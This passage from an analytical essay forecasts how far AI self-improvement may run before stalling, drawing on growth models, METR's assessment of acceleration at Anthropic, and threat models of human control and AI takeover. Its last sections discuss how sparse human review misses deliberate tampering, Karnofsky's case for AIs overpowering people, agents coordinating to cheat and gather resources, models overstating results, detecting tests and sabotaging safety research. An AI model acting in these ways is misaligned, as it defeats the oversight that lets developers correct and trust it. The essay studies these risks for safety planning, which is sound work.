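The table also depends on r falling evenly, for which there is no direct evidence. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might fall steeply long before software nears its limits, if further progress needs experiments too large for the company's chips, or they might stay high until software is within a factor of ten of those limits. Davidson has since leaned towards an early fall. Even if r were 4 on the day of full automation, with limits 15 orders of magnitude away, he thinks there is a good chance it would fall below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, whereas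 in the model it would stay above 1 for more than 11.

### The simulation results

Since nobody knows the inputs, Davidson and Houlden drew many random sets of values from the four ranges and ran the calculation for each. They then counted how often a given amount of AI progress happened within a short period.

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
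| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and say that at most one significant figure should be taken seriously. They conclude more broadly that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster than it is now, and might be ten times faster. A thirtyfold speed-up would need about 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, or a new kind of AI that improves without large increases in effective compute.

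For comparison, they estimate that *AI 2027*'s central forecast amounts to about ten years of progress in 13 months, and their own model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

Finnveden worked out why the percentages are what they are. Three years of AI progress is 24 software doublings. If r stayed at 1, completing them in a year would require f to be above 6, and the median f is 8. Values of r well above 1 make finishing within a year much more likely, and values well below 1 make it much less likely. Since the medians for f and r are both slightly favourable, the probability of finishing within a year is slightly better than even.

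The most extreme outcome, ten years of progress within one year, requires r to stay high and the limits to be more than ten years of progress away, each with a probability of about 60%. When Finnveden ran Davidson and Houlden's tool with r constant until software hit the ceiling, 33% of runs reached this outcome, close to the product of the two probabilities. Letting r decline evenly on the way to the ceiling, an assumption with no direct support, nearly halves the share to just under 20%.

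The LessWrong critic's main complaint was that the model is "far more detailed than its inputs are known". Forty pages, a growth equation and a simulation could lead readers to think the size of the explosion had been measured, when many of the inputs are a few people's guesses. Davidson answered that the model itself is only four lines of code, and that most of the paper examines each input from several angles. The simulation works out what the guesses imply and lets others substitute their own. Davidson accepted that the presentation could mislead. The introduction had said the paper would show "exactly" how dramatic the explosion would be, and Davidson removed that word and added warnings about guesswork.

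Changing the inputs shows how much the guesswork matters. After Finnveden's comment, Davidson raised the upper estimate for the gap between human learning and the limits from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of fifteen years within four months went from almost nothing to about 10%. The critic is therefore right about the most extreme outcomes in the forecast. The more modest result depends on r and f, for which there is at least some evidence.

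Like Tadepalli, another reader objected to counting greater capability as extra copies, and added that evidence about ordinary researchers may be a poor guide to superhuman ones. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would come from more capable AI. He said the model unrealistically converts greater capability into extra copies and unrealistically lets extra copies keep helping without limit, but that these two assumptions may cancel out.

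Davidson also checked how much capability gains speed up research. The median inputs imply that ten times more effective training compute makes research four times faster. A separate calculation, based on a survey of researchers and Greenblatt's estimates, gave only 2.2 times, though the figure might be higher if the company used the whole gain for capability. If 2.2 is closer to the truth, r is lower than 1.2 and the stall comes earlier.

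Davidson and Houlden count data as software, but much past progress came from having enough compute to learn from text that already existed on the internet. More AI researchers can't find another body of text that large, so they would have to create tasks, simulated environments and examples themselves. Davidson called the neglect of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but noted that AI-made material could target the skills that most need improvement.

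### Progress before full automation

The main simulation starts with a sudden jump in the speed of progress. In reality, AI that can do half or three-quarters of the research will speed up progress before any system can do it all. If full automation makes progress 30 times faster, slightly weaker systems may already have made it 10 times faster and used up many of the easy improvements, in which case the simulation would overestimate how much progress follows.

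Davidson and Houlden therefore ran a variant with a gradual start. AI speeds up software progress by 10% at first, rising over five years to a factor of between 2 and 32. Compute grows 4,096-fold over the same period and then stops growing. Because this run begins earlier, when less of the easy progress has been used up, they raise the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and move the limits from 11 years away to 14.

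| AI progress within one year | Sudden start | Gradual start |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years | 17% | 32% |

The figures for a sudden start come from a separate set of random draws, so they differ slightly from the main results.

The version that allows for earlier progress predicts a larger explosion because its inputs also changed. Davidson explained in reply to a reader that the new inputs outweigh the effect of the gradual start, which produces a slower explosion with the original inputs. The rise from 17% to 32% therefore shows how much the forecast depends on the deductions for progress before full automation, which are themselves guesses.

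The variant's percentages should not be used as the probability of a middle or late stall. Those stalls are both measured from full automation with compute fixed, whereas some of the variant's fastest years may include progress made before AI could do all the research, and compute grows during part of the run. A forecaster who expects a long run-up should instead keep the sudden-start calculation and lower r, f and N to match the progress already made. For example, if the run-up used 24 of the 88 doublings, an even decline would lower r from 1.2 to about 0.87. With f still at 8, the stall would come after about 23 further doublings instead of 48.

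Compute will probably also keep growing after full automation. In the comments on his post with Houlden, Davidson estimates that this would add between half a year and a year of AI progress in the first year. That is small compared with the middle case's 4.4 years, but large compared with the early case's 1.6.

### A stall within one order of magnitude

In a 2025 article, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden cite the article and predict that the explosion will probably last for at least several orders of magnitude.

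A tenfold gain in training efficiency equals between six and seven software doublings, less than half the number before the early stall. Under the constant-r rule, a loop with f = 8 and p = 0.3 stalls after so few doublings only if r is about 0.4, the lowest value in Davidson and Houlden's range. That loop would complete its doublings in about seven months and advance AI by less than a year's worth of progress. A smaller initial speed-up could also cause a stall this early, but most of the simulation's draws do not stall this early.

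This doesn't count much against Erdil and Barnett, because the simulation fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1 in every run. If it were about 0.7, a shortage of experiments would stop the speed-up after at most six software doublings, and the simulation's percentages don't account for that possibility.

A forecaster can adjust the simulation's results by hand to include the possibility that the elasticity is 0.7, which would leave almost no chance of three years of progress in one year. If the forecaster gives that possibility a one-in-three chance, the simulation's 57% applies only to the other two-thirds of cases, so the overall probability falls to 38%. The same adjustment lowers the chance of ten years of progress from 18% to 12%.

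## Checking the forecast against AI research today

The forecasts so far begin at full automation, which no company has reached. But AI already does enough research for us to test their assumptions that automation speeds up progress and that faster progress then makes the automation more powerful.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores and its records of training compute, headcount and AI use. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

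METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
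| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years' worth in one year. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the 95% interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

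The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The public record fits a single jump in April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of that jump. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the scores of later internal models make a single jump hard to defend, and the newest of these models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

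METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgement very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was the biggest. New training methods may also have contributed. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. But companies were already releasing reasoning models well before October 2025, so these models explain less of the acceleration since then.

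Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the information a forecaster would most want for predicting where self-improvement might stall.

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no clear obstacle that would keep research from speeding up more in the coming twelve months. That makes a slowdown during 2027 less likely, but it hardly helps in judging whether a stall would be early, middle or late. Those stalls come after full automation, with compute fixed. Anthropic's compute is still growing, and its AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life" in that direction.

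### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI progress is now twice as fast while compute has grown at its usual rate, software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each supplied half of earlier progress. In that case, software would now be improving three times as fast, with twelve doublings a year instead of four. This is a large change, but well below the eightfold speed-up they expect at full automation.

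Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the speed of software progress to infer the speed of the people and AI producing it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, a threefold gain in software progress needs a ninefold gain in labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the gain in labour today is tenfold.

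That means every researcher working ten times as fast. Hiring more researchers would be a poor way to get the same effect. If we allow for duplicated work as Davidson and Houlden do, Anthropic would need about 39 times as many researchers to make software improve three times as fast.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on Slack, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and people can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without AI.

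The agreement also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which Cotra assumes is 1. At an elasticity of 0.71, tripling the pace of software would require researchers to be about 22 times faster. The staff's figure of 12 lies between the speedups required at the two elasticities, so we cannot tell from it which elasticity is right. At 0.71, even infinitely fast researchers would not double today's pace, and a company could be close to that ceiling while its progress still looked healthy.

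### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether AI progress had become self-sustaining, meaning it would keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. Their test multiplies three numbers, and the product must exceed 1 for progress to be self-sustaining.

- **The return to research.** Training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, which gives a value of 1.
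- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** A 1% gain in training efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points, which gives a value of 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and almost nobody has measured it.

The product exceeds 1 if the unknown number is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Cunningham and colleagues explain that Anthropic would therefore pass the test if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

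The actual figure comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below 15%.

The researchers think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. It also describes people's own tasks, and a gain in labour raises total research effort by less. However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models probably add more per point than the early ones did. The twelvefold figure from the October polls would imply an average of 15% per point only if the gain came from at most 16 points of progress. Progress had already reached 16 points with Opus 4.8,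 so the average is probably still below the 15% threshold.

The threshold is as uncertain as the observed 9% it is compared with. Epoch AI's best guess is that training efficiency now improves tenfold a year. With the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the observed 9%. But companies now use much more compute to run AI for research. Counting that as research effort would lower the return and raise the threshold again.

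A second method in the same paper gives a less encouraging answer. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running a model imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15–30% more AI workers. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. To reach the 15% threshold, that share would have to be about half at the high end of the range and the whole budget at the low end. Outsiders have no data on the share, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect it is still low.

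If the share were 10%, the loop would be five to ten times too weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) likewise argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and says that better data could change his estimate. He also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment has since made that claim much harder to defend.

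In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects the loop to weaken as companies automate more, because adding agents and compute brings more repetition and friction. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers get many ideas to work together in one model. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, where improving one skill can damage others.

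The growth model already accounts for part of this objection by allowing for duplicated work. The rest is a prediction that returns will fall faster than the model assumes. In March 2026, Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress first, so the twofold speed-up at Anthropic does not refute his prediction.

### Why both can be true

A loop can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to sustain itself. Let G be the product of the three numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' test. Suppose that growth in staff and compute produces one unit of progress. The improved AI then produces G more units, the AI improved by those produces G² more, and so on. If G is below 1, the total is

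1 + G + G² + … = 1/(1 − G)

A G of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace for as long as staff and compute keep growing steadily. If they stop growing, they no longer add a new unit of improvement, so each round is half the size of the last and progress slows.

| G | Long-run pace, compared with no loop | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1× | Loop ten times too weak (Naam) |
| 0.2 | 1.25× | Loop five times too weak (Naam) |
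| 0.42 | 1.7× | METR's 1.9×, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI |
| 0.59 | 2.4× | Gain of 9% per ECI point (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| 0.8 | 5× | Illustration |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising | Self-sustaining acceleration |

METR's estimate and the 9% figure are therefore compatible, and both fit a loop with roughly half the strength it needs. Naam's range fits less well, because a loop that weak would speed up progress by at most a quarter. His range could still be right if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range or if AI caused little of it. If we use the 1.4 figure for all developers and again attribute 80% of the acceleration to AI, G is 0.24, only slightly above Naam's range.

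The formula describes a loop that has had time to settle, but Anthropic's acceleration is only about a year old. A loop with a G above 1 would also pass through a twofold speed-up on its way to higher speeds. To distinguish it from a loop that settles, an observer would need to know whether the pace keeps rising while staff and compute grow at constant rates. METR's figures can't yet show this because they give one average for the past year.

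G is also likely to change, rising as AI takes over more of the research and falling as ideas get harder to find or experiments become scarce. A G of 0.5 today is consistent with an r of 0.6 or 1.2 after full automation.

### Mathematics and the cost of experiments

Epoch AI tested autonomous research directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 recovered 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

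One task is a small sample, but the result fits METR's finding that AI helps researchers much more than it replaces them. It also shows why a company can't simply count the discoveries its agents report. If people have to check each one, their time limits how fast the loop can run.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this weakness to disappear soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Earlier in the year, he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

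Mathematics is a good precedent for the parts of AI research where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. A computer can verify a formal proof quickly, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but rarely succeed at complex debugging.

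A new training method is different because testing it requires expensive training runs, and a million AI researchers with a mathematician's ability would still have to share the same chips. But better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed, and AI has improved at choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

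The advance in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI will provide abundant, highly capable research labour, and so that the initial speed-up will be large. It is much weaker evidence of how long the speed-up will last, which depends on whether that labour can keep finding improvements with a fixed supply of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that progress could accelerate in "narrow" abilities, such as mathematics and code, while "broad" abilities lag behind. If the hardest parts of AI research need broad abilities, self-improvement could stall even as AI solved ever harder mathematical problems.

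### Company thresholds

Anthropic uses the speed of progress to decide when automated research calls for stronger precautions. According to Cotra's summary, the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions. First, Anthropic observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Second, AI is a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

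In August, the company's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above it. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's interval for the benchmark scores runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depended mostly on how it chose to treat the uncertainty. METR also compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a slow stretch, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. A faster baseline would make the speed-up smaller.

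METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

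A speed threshold has the advantage of applying before full automation. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI could do all of it. A company that waited for full automation might have little time to prepare.

But crossing the threshold is weak evidence of how far AI will go. The loops behind the early, middle and late stalls all start at the same eightfold speed, but they end after 15, 48 and 80 software doublings because their returns and limits differ. All three could have passed through a factor of two on the way to full automation. So could a loop with a G of 0.5, which would never sustain itself unless it became stronger. Someone planning for how far AI will go needs to know how the pace changes as software improves.

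### Measurements that would reveal a stall

The most direct sign of a coming stall is that each software doubling takes longer than the last when compute is fixed. In the early case, the doubling time grows twofold within about two and a half months of full automation, more than a year before the stall. In the middle case, doublings start to lengthen about 25 months before the stall, but the change is hard to see at first. A year after full automation, they still take only 17 days, compared with 9 days at their fastest. A company that measured the doubling time every month would have about a year and a half of clear warning.

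Current measurements are too imprecise to check the forecast, and AI companies keep most of the necessary data private. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that these companies could collect and reasonably share. The table lists these figures and adds ways a forecaster could interpret them.

| Measurement | If the loop is getting stronger | If a stall is approaching |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training efficiency, with research inputs recorded | Efficiency grows faster than inputs | Inputs grow faster than efficiency |
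| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Rises towards 15% and beyond | Levels off or falls |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI | More AI labour brings proportionally more results | Spending on AI labour rises but results do not |
| Share of technical advances that AI makes alone | Rises even where results are costly to check | Rises only where results are cheap to check |

Growth in efficiency is probably the most valuable of these, because it was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulation. The third row would be most informative if companies also ran the experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose, which use randomly chosen compute budgets.

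Research productivity is the hardest to measure. METR used to compare how quickly software developers worked with and without AI, but METR (2026) reported in February that many now refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. The developers who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so the results probably understate the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of extra capability instead. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, so nobody would have to give up AI. This would also measure the productivity gain per ECI point, which a comparison with no AI does not.

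Surveys are cheaper, but METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex questions about their own productivity accurately. Counts of code can exaggerate productivity gains. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates how much more productive they are. METR (2026) shows how to adjust for this. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, eight times as much code of the same quality makes that researcher about 2.8 times as productive.

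Outsiders can also follow public research. METR's *Notes* include one study of whether discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security have sped up, and another of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR separated the speedrun improvements made by people from those made by AI agents. Records like these show who made each advance and how large it was. But they cover small models, so they can't show whether the same improvements work at the scale of a leading company.

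### False signs

Benchmark scores can flatten while AI keeps improving. A model that already solves 98% of a test can gain only two more points, and those points may depend on a few flawed questions. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated in this way. A composite index helps measure further progress only while it includes enough tasks that the best models still fail.

A pause in compute growth can also look like a stall. If software and compute contributed equally to past progress, tripling the pace of software improvement while compute grows as usual doubles the overall rate of progress. If compute then stops growing, progress falls to 1.5 times the old rate, even though software has not slowed. The opposite mistake, missing a real software stall because faster compute growth hides it, is more dangerous for a planner. If software fell back to its old pace while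 compute began to grow twice as fast, progress would also be 1.5 times the old rate.

Changes in how companies use compute can have similar effects. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that the length of task that AI can complete was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. A company can rapidly increase the compute it uses for reinforcement learning while that is a small share of its total, but not once it is a large share. The resulting slowdown would come from the end of this shift in compute use, and AI research could still be getting more productive.

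Some signs of acceleration are just as unreliable. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. If models were improving faster at passing the tests than at writing usable code, the scores would exaggerate the models' value to research.

Release dates can be a misleading measure of progress, because a company appears to stall when it holds back its best model and to leap ahead when it releases several months of work at once. METR therefore recorded when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, since a model can speed up research from that day even if it is never released.

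## What the stall point means for human control of AI

People control an AI system when they can check its work, notice if it deceives them, and correct it or switch it off. Control matters most if the system is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Control is already hard before the first software doubling after full automation, and each doubling makes it harder.

### The first day of full automation

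Davidson and Houlden's example company replaces 1,000 human researchers with 30,000 expert-level AIs that think at 30 times human speed. Suppose it keeps all 1,000 people as reviewers, and each can check in an hour what an expert would take a day to produce. In an eight-hour day, the reviewers check 8,000 expert-days of work. The AIs produce 900,000 in the same time, so people check less than 1% of the AIs' work.

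A 1% sample is enough to find common mistakes, but not to reliably find rare, deliberate tampering. If the AIs had tampered with 100 of the day's 900,000 pieces of work, a random sample would have a 59% chance of including at least one. With ten, the chance would be 9%. A real company would use automatic tests and other AIs to check most of the work, but its reviewers would then depend on those AIs and have to establish that they were reliable too.

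The AIs' speed adds to the problem. If a manager takes a weekend to think about a worrying result, each AI gets two months of thinking time, unless the company suspends its AIs while people decide.

Even so, people start with advantages. The AIs are no more capable than their best reviewers, who can follow the reasoning in any work they check. The AIs also run on one company's chips, so the company can retrain them or turn them off.

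### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs would not need to be smarter than people to overpower them. He sets aside whether AIs would want to, and asks what would happen if they worked together to do so.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more compute than running it. He estimates that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That is over 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy might be as skilled as a highly paid scientist, engineer or trader. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. People would then face a hostile population of roughly their own size and ability.

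Davidson and Houlden's 30,000 AIs do the work of only 900,000 people, but they are the research staff. A company that sells AI would run many more for its customers. With Greenblatt's mix of extra copies, speed and capability, the research staff alone would match 300 million people after about 35 software doublings. That point falls between the early and middle stalls, and the median loop reaches it in just under a year. By then each AI would also be far more capable than any person, so the company would face both Karnofsky's problem of numbers and a problem of superior ability.

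Critics object that AIs have no bodies and that people could turn off the servers. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit people and operate machines remotely, and he thinks a large population of them would probably find a way to protect itself, especially if AIs around the world worked together, including those that people were counting on for help. He expects some warning signs, but compares them to those before a revolution, when people can go from peace to fighting very quickly.

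A stronger objection is that many companies and governments would have AI, and so would balance one another. Karnofsky answers that this balance fails if the AIs cooperate with one another against people, so the argument depends mainly on whether they would. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of AI agents that coordinated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. That shows AIs can cooperate, but cooperation is much easier among copies working inside one developer than among rival companies' systems.

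The world may also be unable to find work for hundreds of millions of new AI workers within a year. If so, AIs would gain money and influence more slowly than Karnofsky expects. This concern applies less to AI research, because full automation means that AIs are already doing that work.

His argument therefore shows only that human-level AI could be dangerous. It gives planners a reason to learn what goals their AIs have before the number of AIs grows.

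### A margin that shrinks with each doubling

Today's AI is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of such harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. The company had rated it very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

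METR checked the new rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

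METR's review was light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Anthropic's case rests on several claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage. If METR is right, the case depends mostly on the claim about capabilities, which is the one that software progress undermines. At Greenblatt's rates, each software doubling adds about 0.15 standard deviations of human ability. Anthropic acknowledges that the relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, models could gain strong covert capabilities within a few doublings.

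Some of the safety margin will be gone before AI research is fully automated. METR (2026) thought, with some uncertainty, that even Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The AIs that start the self-improvement loop will therefore be more capable than the July models that METR judged to be low-risk.

The remaining margin is also becoming harder to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are increasingly difficult to measure. A developer could rely instead on alignment tests, but METR (2026) warned in March that a model may be able to detect when it is being tested, which would make the results less reliable.

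Good behaviour from models that people can supervise is weak evidence of how models they can't supervise will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), written for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

### Control at the early, middle and late stalls

The table applies Greenblatt's rates to the example company, which keeps its 1,000 reviewers throughout. The last row measures only the volume of work, not how hard it is to understand.

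| | Full automation | Early stall | Middle stall | Late stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | 30,000 | 240,000 | 30 million | 1.8 billion |
| Speed, relative to people | 30× | 45× | 120× | 280× |
| Gain in capability, in standard deviations | 0 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| AI thinking time per human hour | 30 hours | 2 days | 5 days | 12 days |
| Share of work that people can check | 1 in 110 | 1 in 1,350 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 60 million |

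At an early stall, people could probably still check the most important work. An expert can often follow an argument they could not have come up with, and a gain of two standard deviations leaves AI close enough to the best people for this to help. Deception would be much harder to notice, because the chance of sampling at least one of 100 tampered pieces of work falls from 59% to 7%, and more capable AIs would also hide their tampering better. If the company noticed a problem, it could still correct its systems, unless it depended on them too heavily to be willing to turn them off.

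A middle stall comes after six years' worth of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden note that it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three to get to o3, so the AI at the stall would be about as far ahead of the AI at full automation as o3 is ahead of GPT-2. People could judge results, such as whether a program runs faster or a drug works, but they could rarely judge the reasoning or tell whether a design that worked in every test had a flaw that would matter later. They would need other AIs to look for deception and explain the findings. Correcting a system would also become riskier, because people might not understand what else the correction changed.

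If self-improvement stalled late, human checking would contribute almost nothing. Greenblatt's rates have no support this far beyond human ability, so nobody can say in detail what such AIs could do. People would remain in control only if the AIs still accepted correction, and people would have to make sure of that while they could still test it.

A loop that stalls late still passes through the easier levels first. In the reference calculation, it reaches the early stall's level of capability four months after full automation. A company could stop there and work on safety before continuing, if it knew it needed to and was willing.

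### Whether a stall buys time for safety research

A stall could leave the world with AI that is very useful for safety research but unable to overpower people. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. He wants this labour used to make more capable AI safe to develop, to measure how dangerous it is, and to help people hold back development when necessary.

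In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls the most promising range of AI capability a "sweet spot". AI in this range can radically improve safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, but cannot yet disempower humanity, given people's countermeasures. The upper end of the range therefore depends on people's defences as well as on AI. Better safety work would raise that upper end, allowing people to use more capable AI for more safety work.

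Carlsmith doubts that the sweet spot will last long, and a stall is one of the few things that could prolong it. After an early stall, even if software kept its old pace of four doublings a year, the next 15 doublings would take almost four years, compared with two months in the late loop. New chips would speed this up, but companies need time to build them.

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander roughly estimates a 25% chance that AI will take less than one year to go from expert level to surpassing the greatest human geniuses, a 50% chance that it will take less than four years, and a 75% chance that it will take less than ten. His main evidence is that AI crossed a similar gap in chess and Go within a few years. If the sweet spot lasted as long as this transition, there would be a three-in-four chance of having at least a year to use it. But Karnofsky's argument implies that it could end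 sooner, once there were enough human-level AIs.

The sweet spot also may not exist. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* objected that capability is not a single quantity, and that an AI's safety depends on much besides its capability. AI improves fastest at tasks where answers are easy to check. If hacking is easy to check and safety research is not, AI could become dangerous before it becomes useful for safety research.

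That difference in how easily work can be checked is also the main difficulty with handing safety research to AI. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on alignment tests, outsiders can't easily tell whether its training made it safer or just taught it to pass them. A thousand AIs doing safety research could also produce more papers than people could judge.

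Some safety work is easier to check. If an AI claims that another model behaves dangerously in some situation, people can test the claim by recreating that situation, but they can't recreate every situation to confirm that a model is always safe. AI labour should therefore help people find problems well before it can show that none remain. A stall would then be valuable even if nobody solved alignment during it, because people would learn which of their systems not to trust.

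The AI doing the research may be misaligned. Carlsmith lists this among his most serious concerns, because such an AI could do good work on capabilities while deliberately doing poor work on safety. Giving it more safety work may also give it more opportunities to do harm. Carlsmith discusses the problem at greater length in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* The objection is less serious at an early stall, when experts can still judge much of the work, than at a middle one. This is a reason to start such research as early as possible, while AIs are still weak enough for people to catch many of their errors.

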